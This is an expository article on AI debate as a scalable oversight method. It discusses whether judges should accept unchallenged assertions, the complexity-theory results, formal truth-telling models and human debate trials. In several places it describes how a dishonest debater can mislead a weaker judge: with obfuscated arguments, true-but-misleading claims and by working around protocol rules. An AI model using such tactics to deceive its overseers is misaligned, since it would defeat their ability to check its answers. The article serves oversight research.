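# Whether a debate judge can be forced to concede a claim by bare assertion

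## What a debate judge is asked to do with a claim

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways a weak supervisor can give accurate feedback to a strong system.

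*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Each debater plays to maximise its chance of winning. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters learn by self-play, with the judge's verdicts as their reward. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

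The method's usefulness depends on the premise that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the premise holds, a debater who lies loses to a competent opponent, and training should push both sides towards an honest equilibrium, where neither could win more often by being dishonest. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical claim that could hold in one setting and fail in another. They also draw an analogy with complexity theory, where a judge with modest computing power can settle far harder questions by hearing a debate than by checking answers alone.

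The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further way to change the judge's mind and resigns. Neither debater gives a source, yet both replies sway the judge. Each reply is supported by the fact that the other debater would gain from exposing an error and has let it pass.

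In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train one Gemini model both as a generator that solves a mathematics problem and as a critic that argues against the solution. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the training reward.) A weaker Gemini model, which stays fixed throughout training, acts as judge and votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is correct. The generator's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

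### Why the judge meets claims it cannot check

A judge who could check every claim would have little need of debaters, so experiments use judges who know less than the debaters or are less capable. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), human debaters had a long science fiction story and a question about it, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters chose to reveal. General knowledge was almost no help because the stories are fiction. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge and debaters read the same question, but the judge is typically a less capable model and may be unable to tell whether a line of a derivation is right even when it can see the whole derivation.

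A judge's attention is also limited. Michael and colleagues accounted for this in the judge's score, log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Each further round had to provide enough information to offset the 0.05 deduction, so a judge who asked for support on every point would score lower.

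The judge still needs some access to the facts. When the material is too large for the judge to read, Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small pieces of it, on the condition that a revealed piece cannot be a lie. Their example of a hopeless case is a coin flip that nobody ever shows, where the judge learns nothing however long two debaters argue over heads or tails.

### Assertion, argument, evidence and quotation

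A bare assertion is a claim made without an argument, evidence or a checkable reference. Suppose a judge who has not read a story must decide whether its lighthouse keeper put out the lamp on purpose. One debater begins with a bare assertion that the keeper did. When the opponent asks why anyone should think so, the debater answers that the keeper earned salvage money from wrecks. This is an argument because it gives a reason for the claim, although the reason is itself a bare assertion until something supports it. The debater then offers evidence, saying that the keeper's logbook shows the lamp was full of oil an hour before it went dark. The logbook exists in the story apart from the debater's word, but the judge still has only the debater's description of it. Finally, the debater copies out the log entry, "Filled the lamp at eleven," and software confirms that these words occur in the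 text, so the judge now has a checkable quotation.

Even the quotation establishes only that the words are in the story. The judge has to work out from the debaters' free text, where bare assertions appear, whether the keeper wrote the log truthfully and whether a full lamp shows intent.

Some debate experiments mark verified quotations so that the judge can distinguish them from the debaters' own words. In the study by Michael and colleagues, a debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be certified quotation, highlighted in yellow. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a tool to check their model debaters' quotes against the source and tag each one as verified or unverified, and they told the judge to trust only the verified ones. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of both studies, says in the talk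 *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that debaters should also back any contingent factual claim with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run.

None of this settles how the judge should treat an unsupported claim that the opponent doesn't challenge. Bowman's standard lets the judge stay at 50–50 if the side that argued better has not made a complete case. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent's inability to refute a claim makes it more reliable, even without explicit evidence. They offer this as a hypothesis about why debaters quoted less than lone experts did. Judges who follow these two approaches could give different weight to the same claim in the same transcript.

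*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes a judge who treats a critic's speech as a claim to verify from one who treats it as testimony to summarise. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the first judge traces the program with that input, while the second records that the critic reports a failure and weighs the report.

### Granting a claim and believing it

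To concede a claim is to grant it, so that it counts as settled for the rest of the exchange. A person can concede a claim without believing it. A lawyer may accept the other side's date for a contract because it doesn't affect the outcome of the case, even while privately thinking it is wrong. A juror can also come to believe something that neither side has formally established.

Formal models of dialogue treat belief and commitment separately. Parsons and Sklar, in work on dialogue games between software agents, give each agent a set of beliefs and a separate commitment store, the public record of what the agent has said and must answer for. They usually assume that the beliefs stay fixed during the dialogue and only the store changes. In *A dialogue model of belief*, one party infers another's beliefs from that party's commitments, so the beliefs are not themselves part of the record.

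AI debate seldom has such a record for the judge. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues reported a probability for each answer at every turn, which measures belief in the answer. In the 2026 set-up of Kenton and colleagues, the judge rules on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the reasoning is sound. An experimenter can therefore see that a judge sided with a debater without seeing which claims the judge took as settled. A judge might reach the right verdict after accepting a false statement, or reject a debater's answer while believing most of what that debater said.

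### Three ways to force a concession

Computer scientists and philosophers studied forced concessions well before AI debate, in persuasion dialogues, which are rule-governed exchanges that start from a conflict of opinion and aim to resolve it by argument. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) describes two or more participants who each try to bring the others round to their own view, so the listener is also a player. Such a system includes a protocol that fixes the allowed moves, effect rules that fix how each utterance changes the participants' commitments, and outcome rules. A debater in an AI debate also answers an opponent, but must convince a third party, a person or model that in many versions makes no move until the verdict. "Forcing the judge" can therefore mean three things, not all of which involve forcing the same participant.

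A debate protocol can treat an unanswered claim as conceded. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. Alice can state the colour of a pixel without revealing it. If Bob knows that she is lying, he can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he concedes that she is telling the truth. Bob makes the concession, and the judge only applies the rule. A human judge can disregard the rule, and a model can fail to follow it. In a persuasion dialogue, the same rule can directly change the listener's recorded commitments.

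A debate need not penalize a debater for leaving a claim unanswered. Irving and colleagues contrast their game with competitive debating, where a speaker loses ground for every argument left unanswered. In their game, a debater who exposes one flaw in the opponent's case has done enough and can ignore the rest.

Inference may force someone who has granted certain premises to accept what follows from them, because refusing would be inconsistent. The founding paper's example is a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to four statements about mathematical objects called functors: (1) the free functor from sets to groups is a left adjoint, and its partner is a forgetful functor; (2) there is only one such forgetful functor; (3) a functor has at most one left adjoint; (4) there is only one free functor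 from sets to groups. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the fourth statement follows from the first three. If Alice, one of the debaters, has agreed to the first three but calls the fourth a lie, she loses. She cannot then reject an earlier statement, because she began by saying exactly where the first mistake in the proof was.

Alice has to accept the conclusion because she agreed to the first three statements. The judge never checked those statements and accepts them only because both debaters do, so any falsehood the debaters agree on carries over into the conclusion. In a persuasion dialogue, the premises would be claims the listener had already conceded, after having the chance to refuse each one.

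**By persuasion.** The judge comes to believe the claim. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true, and they ask whether any reply could change the judge's mind about a false opening statement the judge already believed. They concede that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive, and they rely on the opponent to expose the deception. They also consider the extreme case of a message so manipulative that it takes over the reader's judgement. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to do this, which is partly why they recommend short statements. Only the judge's belief matters here. Changing the opponent's mind helps a debater only if it changes how the opponent plays, and in self-play the opponent is a copy of the same model.

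### Consultancy, the baseline for debate

Experimenters test what the opponent contributes by removing the opponent. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, the judge questions a single expert who argues for one assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time. The consultant gets twice a debater's allowance of text and quotations, so the judge receives as much material per round as in a debate. The judge has to raise every challenge, because there is no opponent whose silence could count as a concession.

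Consultancy imitates a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its output. When raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the technique rewards answers that sound true. Consultancy recreates this problem deliberately by having the expert defend a false answer in half the sessions. This also gives the judge the same even starting odds as in a debate between a right and a wrong answer.

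Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, calls consultancy "the usual baseline in debate papers", but it may be too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues (2024) said this of their own comparison, because the consultant could be made to defend a wrong answer. Roger's variant lets the model choose which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues prefer it as the cleaner comparison because it lacks a critic but does not make the model argue for an answer it would reject.

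Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, start from that resemblance and ask how users can accept arguments they could not have produced. In their protocol, only checks that the person carries out count as evidence, and the model's statements do not. One failed check ends the review, and the person rejects the claim by default if the allotted rounds run out before enough checks have passed.

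## Accepting a claim until the opponent challenges it

A judge who questions a lone consultant must either test each claim or take it on trust. With an opponent present, the judge can also accept a claim until the opponent challenges it. The founding paper's analogy with complexity theory depends on this default acceptance. The analogy is based on a theoretical result that holds when both debaters play as well as possible.

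### From checking an answer to judging a debate

To state the result precisely, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads what the debaters say and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

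Working alone, H can answer questions in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one debater proposes an answer and H only checks it, H can answer questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Suppose the question is whether a lorry can visit 50 towns in under 2,000 kilometres. Finding such a route may take a vast search, but H can check a proposed route by adding up 50 distances. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some statement x that H accepts.

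When an opponent can reply, Alice states x, Bob answers with y, and H decides. Alice can be sure of winning only if some statement x wins against every reply y, which gives the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved that they differ.

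The proof is short because it relies mostly on the standard theorem that any PSPACE question has an equivalent formula of this alternating kind, with polynomially many turns and a polynomial-time H. If Alice plays optimally, she wins exactly when the formula is true.

The board game Go, with a limit on the number of turns, illustrates how debate helps a judge. Whether the first player can force a win depends on an enormous tree of moves and replies, but two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, and a novice who knows the rules can count the score. The novice sees only one path through the tree but learns something about all the others, because either player would have taken a better path if one existed. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to solve every PSPACE problem.

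### A disputed total of 1,024 numbers

For example, a judge might have time to do only ten additions and look up one entry in a list of 1,024 numbers. Adding up the whole list would take 1,023 additions. The true total is 52,000, but Alice asserts that it is 52,007, and Bob disputes her total.

Alice must now state a total for each half. She says that the first 512 numbers add up to 25,900 and the last 512 to 26,107, and the judge confirms that these add up to 52,007. Alice's overall total is 7 too high, so the errors in her two halves must also add up to 7, and at least one of the new totals must be wrong. Bob has added up both halves and knows that only the second total is wrong, so he challenges that one. The judge sets the first half aside without examining it, and Alice splits the second half in two again.

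| Round | Entries in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–1,024 | 52,007 | 52,000 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 26,107 | 26,100 |
| 2 | 513–768 | 13,027 | 13,020 |
| 3 | 513–640 | 6,487 | 6,480 |
| 4 | 577–640 | 3,257 | 3,250 |
| 5 | 609–640 | 1,617 | 1,610 |
| 6 | 609–624 | 797 | 790 |
| 7 | 609–616 | 409 | 402 |
| 8 | 613–616 | 202 | 195 |
| 9 | 613–614 | 100 | 93 |
| 10 | 613 | 48 | 41 |

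After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single entry. Alice says that entry 613 is 48, but the judge looks it up and finds 41, so Alice loses.

She could instead have made both halves slightly wrong, or made one 100 too high and the other 93 too low, but then Bob would have had two wrong halves to choose from. She cannot get rid of the error, because each pair of figures has to add up to a figure she has already given.

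Alice states 21 totals during the debate, and the judge checks one of them against the list. The other 20 are bare assertions, for which she shows no working. By adding up her figures, the judge establishes only that they agree with each other.

The judge rejects a false total if, in every round, Bob picks a half whose total Alice gave incorrectly. But if he even once picks a half whose total she gave correctly, say in round four, she can tell the truth for the remaining six rounds, the last entry will match the list, and 52,007 will stand. If Bob never disputes the total, the judge accepts it immediately without looking anything up. When Alice is honest, all her totals are true, so the last entry will match whichever halves Bob picks.

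Doubling the list adds only one round, so a list of about a million numbers takes twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Alice states the count, Bob points to the half of the range where she is lying, and after about *n* rounds the judge tests one number for primality. The best algorithm they cite for computing the count directly takes roughly 2 to the power *n*/2 steps. They treat a long simulation the same way. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and the two continue until they disagree about a single step.

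A judge who accepted nothing by default would learn very little from the debate about the list. The transcript would contain twenty unverified totals and one verified entry, and the judge could infer almost nothing about the sum from one entry out of 1,024. The judge can finish in ten rounds only by accepting the totals for the halves that Bob doesn't challenge.

The method also needs Alice to stick to her claims. If she could revise her overall total after Bob picked a half, Bob could never locate the error. The experiment in the founding paper gives some evidence of how much such commitment matters. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels, which an honest player and a liar took turns to reveal. With four pixels, the honest player won 59.7% of games when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. When the liar had to name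 one false digit in advance, the figure rose to 85.2%. With six pixels, the same requirement raised it from 74.4% to 88.9%. But the players could show only real pixels, so the experiment did not test what happens when a judge accepts false statements by default.

The example is also unusually simple because it uses addition. Irving and colleagues say that a debater could summarise a body of evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of it, and that this works perfectly when the parts combine through simple operations such as addition. They are unsure whether it works in general. If a historian's conclusion rests on twenty weak clues, a judge may have no rule for working out how an error about one clue affects the conclusion.

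### What an opponent's silence is worth

The argument depends on either Alice giving true totals or Bob being able and willing to point to the wrong half. If Alice lies and Bob cannot add up the halves, the judge learns nothing from his silence. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and they rely on self-play to keep the two equally strong.

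Even when debaters are equally strong, an opponent's silence doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in training in which both debaters learn to be honest, they forget how to spot lies because there are none, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. During that time, a judge who accepts unchallenged claims by default would accept false ones.

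Being able to challenge a false claim can also take a great deal of computation. Bob can easily add up 1,024 numbers, but to find which half of a count of primes below 2²⁰⁰ is false, he needs to know the true counts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original argument assumes an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of steps. They design protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Their protocols also cover systems that behave randomly, which the halving method for simulations does not. With that method, Alice could choose the noise so that every step looked plausible while the final result was very improbable, and Bob would have no individual step to object to.

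A debater may know that an argument is false but be unable to say where it fails. Researchers call this problem obfuscated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that the PSPACE result assumes optimal debaters, then mentions this problem.

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), AI alignment researcher Abram Demski asked how a judge who can add only two numbers at a time should treat claims like Alice's totals. He rejected the rule he associated with high-school debating, under which an unopposed statement counts as established and a refutation counts as decisive unless someone refutes it in turn. He objected that this rule rewards whoever speaks last.

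Demski also objected to a judge who simply gives an honest opinion. The first debater can choose the best answer, so after successful training a judge may expect it to be right and believe it regardless of what it argues. In Demski's mock transcript, the first debater wins by bare assertion because of this reputation. It refuses to split a sum into halves because the judge already trusts it more and any further figures would only give the opponent something to attack.

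Paul Christiano, a co-author of the founding paper, replied that what a judge should conclude from silence depends on how much time is left. If there is no time left, the judge should make a best guess. If the debate has room for N + 1 steps and nobody challenges anything, the judge should answer as though each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of N steps. He accepted that this assumption fails early in training. He thought that even late in training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. He called it an open research question how much a judge can infer from a claim being defensible in this sense.

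If the debate over the list had time for only three rounds, a dispute would end with a block of 128 numbers, which the judge cannot add up. Bob might then stay silent about a false total simply because he could not prove it false. For a debate with no steps left, Christiano similarly advises that a judge who hears "X because Y and Z" should not accept X unless Y, Z and the inference are all self-evident.

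Christiano's rule also gives debaters a reason to support their claims. If one debater justifies a position and the other neither justifies its own nor challenges that justification, the one who gave reasons wins. The stubborn first debater in Demski's transcript would therefore lose. Demski still worried that debaters who know when the debate will end could save their indefensible statements for the last moment. He suggested ending debates at random times, so that a debater could never be sure of escaping a challenge.

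Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended the judge who gives an honest opinion. She proposed yes-or-no questions with one debater on each side, which would stop the judge from favouring whoever spoke first. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced the problem. Kosoy also thought debate could be useful without reaching PSPACE, since an AI system might find answers much faster than people can and still explain them in full. The judge could then examine the whole argument and would have little need to accept claims by default.

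### Judging each claim on its merits

Demski returned to the subject in December 2020 with the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He objected that the PSPACE argument requires strange behaviour from a human judge, who must take claims about large computations "as true until proven otherwise". Specifically, the judge must assume that at least one debater is honest.

In the list example, the judge accepts that 512 numbers add up to 25,900 because Bob chose to argue about the other 512. The inference is sound if Bob is a capable opponent who wants to win. But the judge can't independently check that he is, and the figures would look the same if he weren't.

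Demski proposes instead that the judge evaluate each claim on its merits, without assuming anything about whether the debaters could justify it. By his account, debate with such a judge can solve only problems in NP. The judge's main task is to verify the opening answer or choose the better of two, and the rest of the debate protects the judge from being misled. This judge could approve a lorry route after adding up the distances, but could not confirm the total of 1,024 numbers from a few assertions about the two halves of the list. Demski adds a scoring scheme that rewards debaters for conceding when they have no honest reply.

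He did not claim that PSPACE was out of reach. Training might produce honest debaters whose unchallenged claims a judge could safely accept. Or the judge could call a smaller debate on any claim that was too hard to assess, and so settle harder questions without taking the claim on trust.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the reasoning about NP in the comments. He argued that a judge who can check proofs needs only one statement from one debater to reach NP, provided the judge may also say "I don't know". Demski replied that a single statement would be whatever was most convincing, which might have little to do with the truth. He imagined someone who is asked to check a travel route and approves it whenever the AI system calls it "peaceful" or "democratic", without looking at the distances. He thought the later turns of a debate were meant to correct such mistakes. Shah said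 he now better understood why Demski thought a single step was not enough.

The two also differed over what a debater has to provide. Demski said that if the first debater merely states an answer, the second may reply that the first "offers no argument for its position" and score points for that. This is close to the opposite of default acceptance, because an opponent can defeat a bare assertion by pointing out that it comes without an argument, without having to show that it is false.

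### Breaking a question into parts

The title of Demski's essay refers to factored cognition, the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. A common illustration is HCH, an imagined tree of people who each receive a piece of a task and pass smaller pieces on to others. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday, which someone might split into smaller questions about things such as the climate.

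In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah distinguishes two versions of the idea. The strong version holds that, for any question, a person can either answer it directly or find a way to split it up and combine the answers correctly. The weak version holds only that there is a tree of questions in which the person can verify the answers at the ends of the branches directly, and can verify every other answer by assuming the answers below it are correct. It also requires that the person never approve a wrong answer when the answers below it are correct.

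A reader may be able to check that each step of a long mathematical proof follows from earlier ones without knowing how to devise the steps, which is enough for the weak version but not for the strong one. According to Shah, HCH needs the strong version, while debate needs only the weak one and debaters powerful enough to find the tree. An honest debater states an answer along with the answers to the questions directly below it in the tree, and the judge checks that they fit together. In the list example, repeatedly halving the list produces the tree, the judge checks the addition at each level, and the individual entries are at the ends of the branches.

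Shah argued that honesty wins in a debate of unlimited length if the tree is finite. If the first debater is honest, the opponent must either concede or dispute one of the lower answers, and each dispute moves the debate one level down. Eventually they reach a true answer that the judge can verify. With a limit of N levels, the argument would require every question to have a tree at most N levels deep, which Shah said was presumably not the case.

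Demski found a gap in the argument. The opponent might refuse to dispute any of the lower answers and offer a rival argument instead. His example was a debate about 2 + 2. The first debater derives 4 from 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The second replies that 2 + 3 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be one less, which is 5. When asked which of the first debater's steps is wrong, the second says it doesn't know, but that its own argument shows there must be a mistake somewhere. If the debate then moves into the second debater's argument, that debater can keep splitting it up and never reach a contradiction.

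Shah preferred rules that make each debater address the other's argument. If debaters still got around these rules, he said, the debate could explore both arguments, which would take twice the work. The list example has such a rule, since Bob has to pick one of the halves Alice has stated. If he could instead announce a different total and defend it with his own figures, the debate might never narrow her lie down to a single entry.

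Shah also argued that Demski's approach led back to factored cognition. Demski assumed that every bad argument has a defeater, a statement that explains why it fails. A judge could then treat "there is no defeater" as one of the answers in the tree whenever a capable opponent fails to produce one. Demski objected that a person would have to take such an answer on faith. Shah replied that it would be true in equilibrium, where play is optimal. Demski asked how a person could verify that, since working out optimal play is itself a huge computation. Shah then restated the weak version so that such answers count as verified automatically. Demski granted that a judge with a debate system in equilibrium would, in effect, have a way of checking them.

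This check depends on how well the debaters are trained, because an opponent that plays suboptimally can fail to raise a defeater that exists. Demski also pointed out that some true answers have no convincing argument behind them. For example, if Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates and no evidence of the meal survives, no tree of questions leads to "fish", however well the debaters play. Shah thought the honest answer in that case was that nobody can know. By the end of the exchange, Shah had conceded that Demski's assumptions did not seem to imply the weak version, and Demski had conceded that the benefit he claimed for his scoring scheme needed some odd assumptions.

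### When truth-telling wins in a formal model

Kovařík and Carey (2019) model debate as a game in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In their general model, both debaters know the true state of the world. They propose answers simultaneously, then take turns making arguments. At the end, the judge can carry out one experiment before dividing the reward. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to a correct answer, and ε-truth-promoting if the winning answer can be off by at most ε.

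Feature debate is a simpler game used to prove results. The world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number that depends on some of them. On each turn a debater reveals the value of one feature, and the judge updates an estimate of the answer. Each debater gains if the final estimate is close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. If *m* is the final estimate and *a₁* and *a₂* are the two answers, the first debater's reward is |*m* − *a₂*| − |*m* − *a₁*|. With answers of 0.9 and 0.4 and a final estimate of 0.8, the first debater receives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the second loses the same amount.

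Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge believes every feature value the debaters state by default, although the judge can verify only one per debate. They leave lies out of the analysis because an opponent could point out a false value, and the judge could then test it and punish the liar. Their results therefore describe debates in which every statement is true, and show how a judge can still be misled.

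A debate with N rounds is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the worst-case error can be as large as possible, and for some questions the average error is one half.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a debate has ten rounds and the question is whether eleven features all equal 1, which they do. The honest debater can reveal only ten of them, and the opponent reveals irrelevant features to avoid helping. If the judge thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that the last feature is exactly 1 is zero, so the judge's final estimate is 0 when the correct answer is 1.

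Other questions keep the judge undecided or constantly changing sides. If every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the question is whether the number of ones is odd, the judge gives each answer a probability of one half until someone reveals the last relevant feature. If the judge instead expects almost every feature to be 0, but they are all 1, each revelation reverses the judge's answer. Each time, the judge is confident that no more ones will follow, so the outcome depends on when the debate stops.

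A debater can also use true statements to waste time. Kovařík and Carey build a question in which one feature reveals an unlikely problem with the correct answer and another reveals an equally unlikely fix. Before either comes up, the two cancel out in the judge's estimate. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. Several such problems, or a problem that takes several turns to answer, can use up the whole debate.

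They suggest a practical way to check for failures of this kind: measure how much the result depends on who speaks last. In feature debate, if changing the order can move the judge's final estimate by δ, the debate can settle on an answer that is wrong by at least δ/2. A large advantage for the last speaker is therefore a sign that the debate is not tracking the truth.

Truth-telling works better on some kinds of question. If each feature provides independent evidence for or against a claim, the judge can add up the strength of the evidence. Each debater then does best by revealing its strongest evidence, the order of speaking makes no difference, and the remaining error depends on how much evidence each side has not revealed. Debate can also give a good approximation if features become less important in a known way. In one version, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature's value,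 and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L is the most the answer can vary between worlds. After 100 rounds, it is at most L/1,024.

For the exact sum of 1,024 features, feature debate guarantees the right answer only after 1,024 rounds, while Alice and Bob needed ten. They needed fewer because they could make claims about totals, which feature debate does not allow. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this limitation, saying that such high-level claims "seem critical for the success of debate". Allowing them would require effect rules like those Prakken describes for persuasion dialogues. A debater could then lose by contradicting its own answer or an earlier commitment, or by making a claim specific enough for the judge to test and find false.

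## Arguments too large to check and judges who err

An opponent's challenge stops a false claim only if the opponent can find the claim and the judge rules correctly. Both were easy with the 1,024 numbers. In harder disputes, the opponent may know an argument is wrong without being able to say where, or may answer it well and still lose because the judge makes a mistake.

### Rules that dishonest debaters got around

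In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials of the founding paper's protocol in which human debaters argued about physics problems before human judges. The researchers recruited judges online and kept those who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them.

The researchers kept changing the rules because dishonest debaters kept finding ways around them. Some debaters avoided the weak parts of their case, so the researchers had each side list its claims, let the other side object, and sent one disputed claim to the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate. A debater could then make claims that were each true but misleading together, so the researchers let either side also argue in each round about which answer was better given those claims. Debaters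 could also return the dispute to the same point forever. To prevent this, the researchers deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next.

Win-or-lose scoring also encouraged overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%. The exaggerated figure looks better whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano switched to a score that rewards accurate probabilities. If the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual outcome, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false.

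Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity. A debater might say that a skater "speeds up" when she pulls in her arms, which could mean that she spins faster or that she crosses the ice faster. The debater can later choose whichever meaning helps. Under cross-examination, the system saves a copy of the debater at the moment it makes the statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which leaves a definite error to attack, or risk giving inconsistent answers that the opponent can quote to the judge. People can't be copied, so for human debates they suggested questioning a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement.

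Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. Barnes and Christiano used it to extend the PSPACE result to NEXP, the class of questions where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Even under the new rules, a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, which has many steps, only a few of them faulty. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are faulty.

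Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Standard tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. In a slightly tidied version of the example, a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors. A search for a factor can stop at the number's square root, so the debater picks a number X in that range and claims that no factor lies below X and that none lies between X and the square root. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false. But a debater who could always tell which one could find a factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range, and cryptographers believe that factoring a number like this is intractable.

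The same trick works in formal logic for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and argues in two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So step 2 is false if A is true, and step 1 is false if A is false. The debater can split each step again using new statements. To defend A, it picks a statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A is true". Exactly one of the resulting four statements is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements and only one is false. An opponent who can't tell whether A, B and the rest are true has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking it. Bob could narrow down his list by adding up each half, but this opponent has to guess in each of the ten rounds.

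In the physics debates, dishonest debaters chose a subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if it was wrong. They argued that it was true and supported their answer, then repeated the process. Eventually they were either defending something true or had accumulated enough false assumptions to make a false answer easy to defend.

Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can say only that some step is wrong, not which one. To the judge, this is a bare assertion, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Checking individual steps rarely helps, because every step of the sound argument is correct and almost every step of the obfuscated one is too. Two of the honest arguments from the physics debates had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument laid out. On the claims simple enough to judge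 directly, the debaters' widest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Changing the judge's default response to objections that don't name a faulty step doesn't solve the problem. If the judge ignores these objections, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge accepts them, a dishonest debater can defeat any long, true argument with one unsupported sentence.

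A reader of the post proposed holding a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that experts often recognise such arguments by a feel for the subject that they may be unable to justify to a judge. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA-2048 example to defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge by explaining that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime.

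Another reader suggested that both sides write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands. The researchers agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out. If the debaters have polynomial computing time, debate then covers only MA, which is roughly NP with a randomized checker that has a small chance of error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if checking random parts would reveal a flaw. The argument must be either fairly small or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

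### Writing out the whole argument

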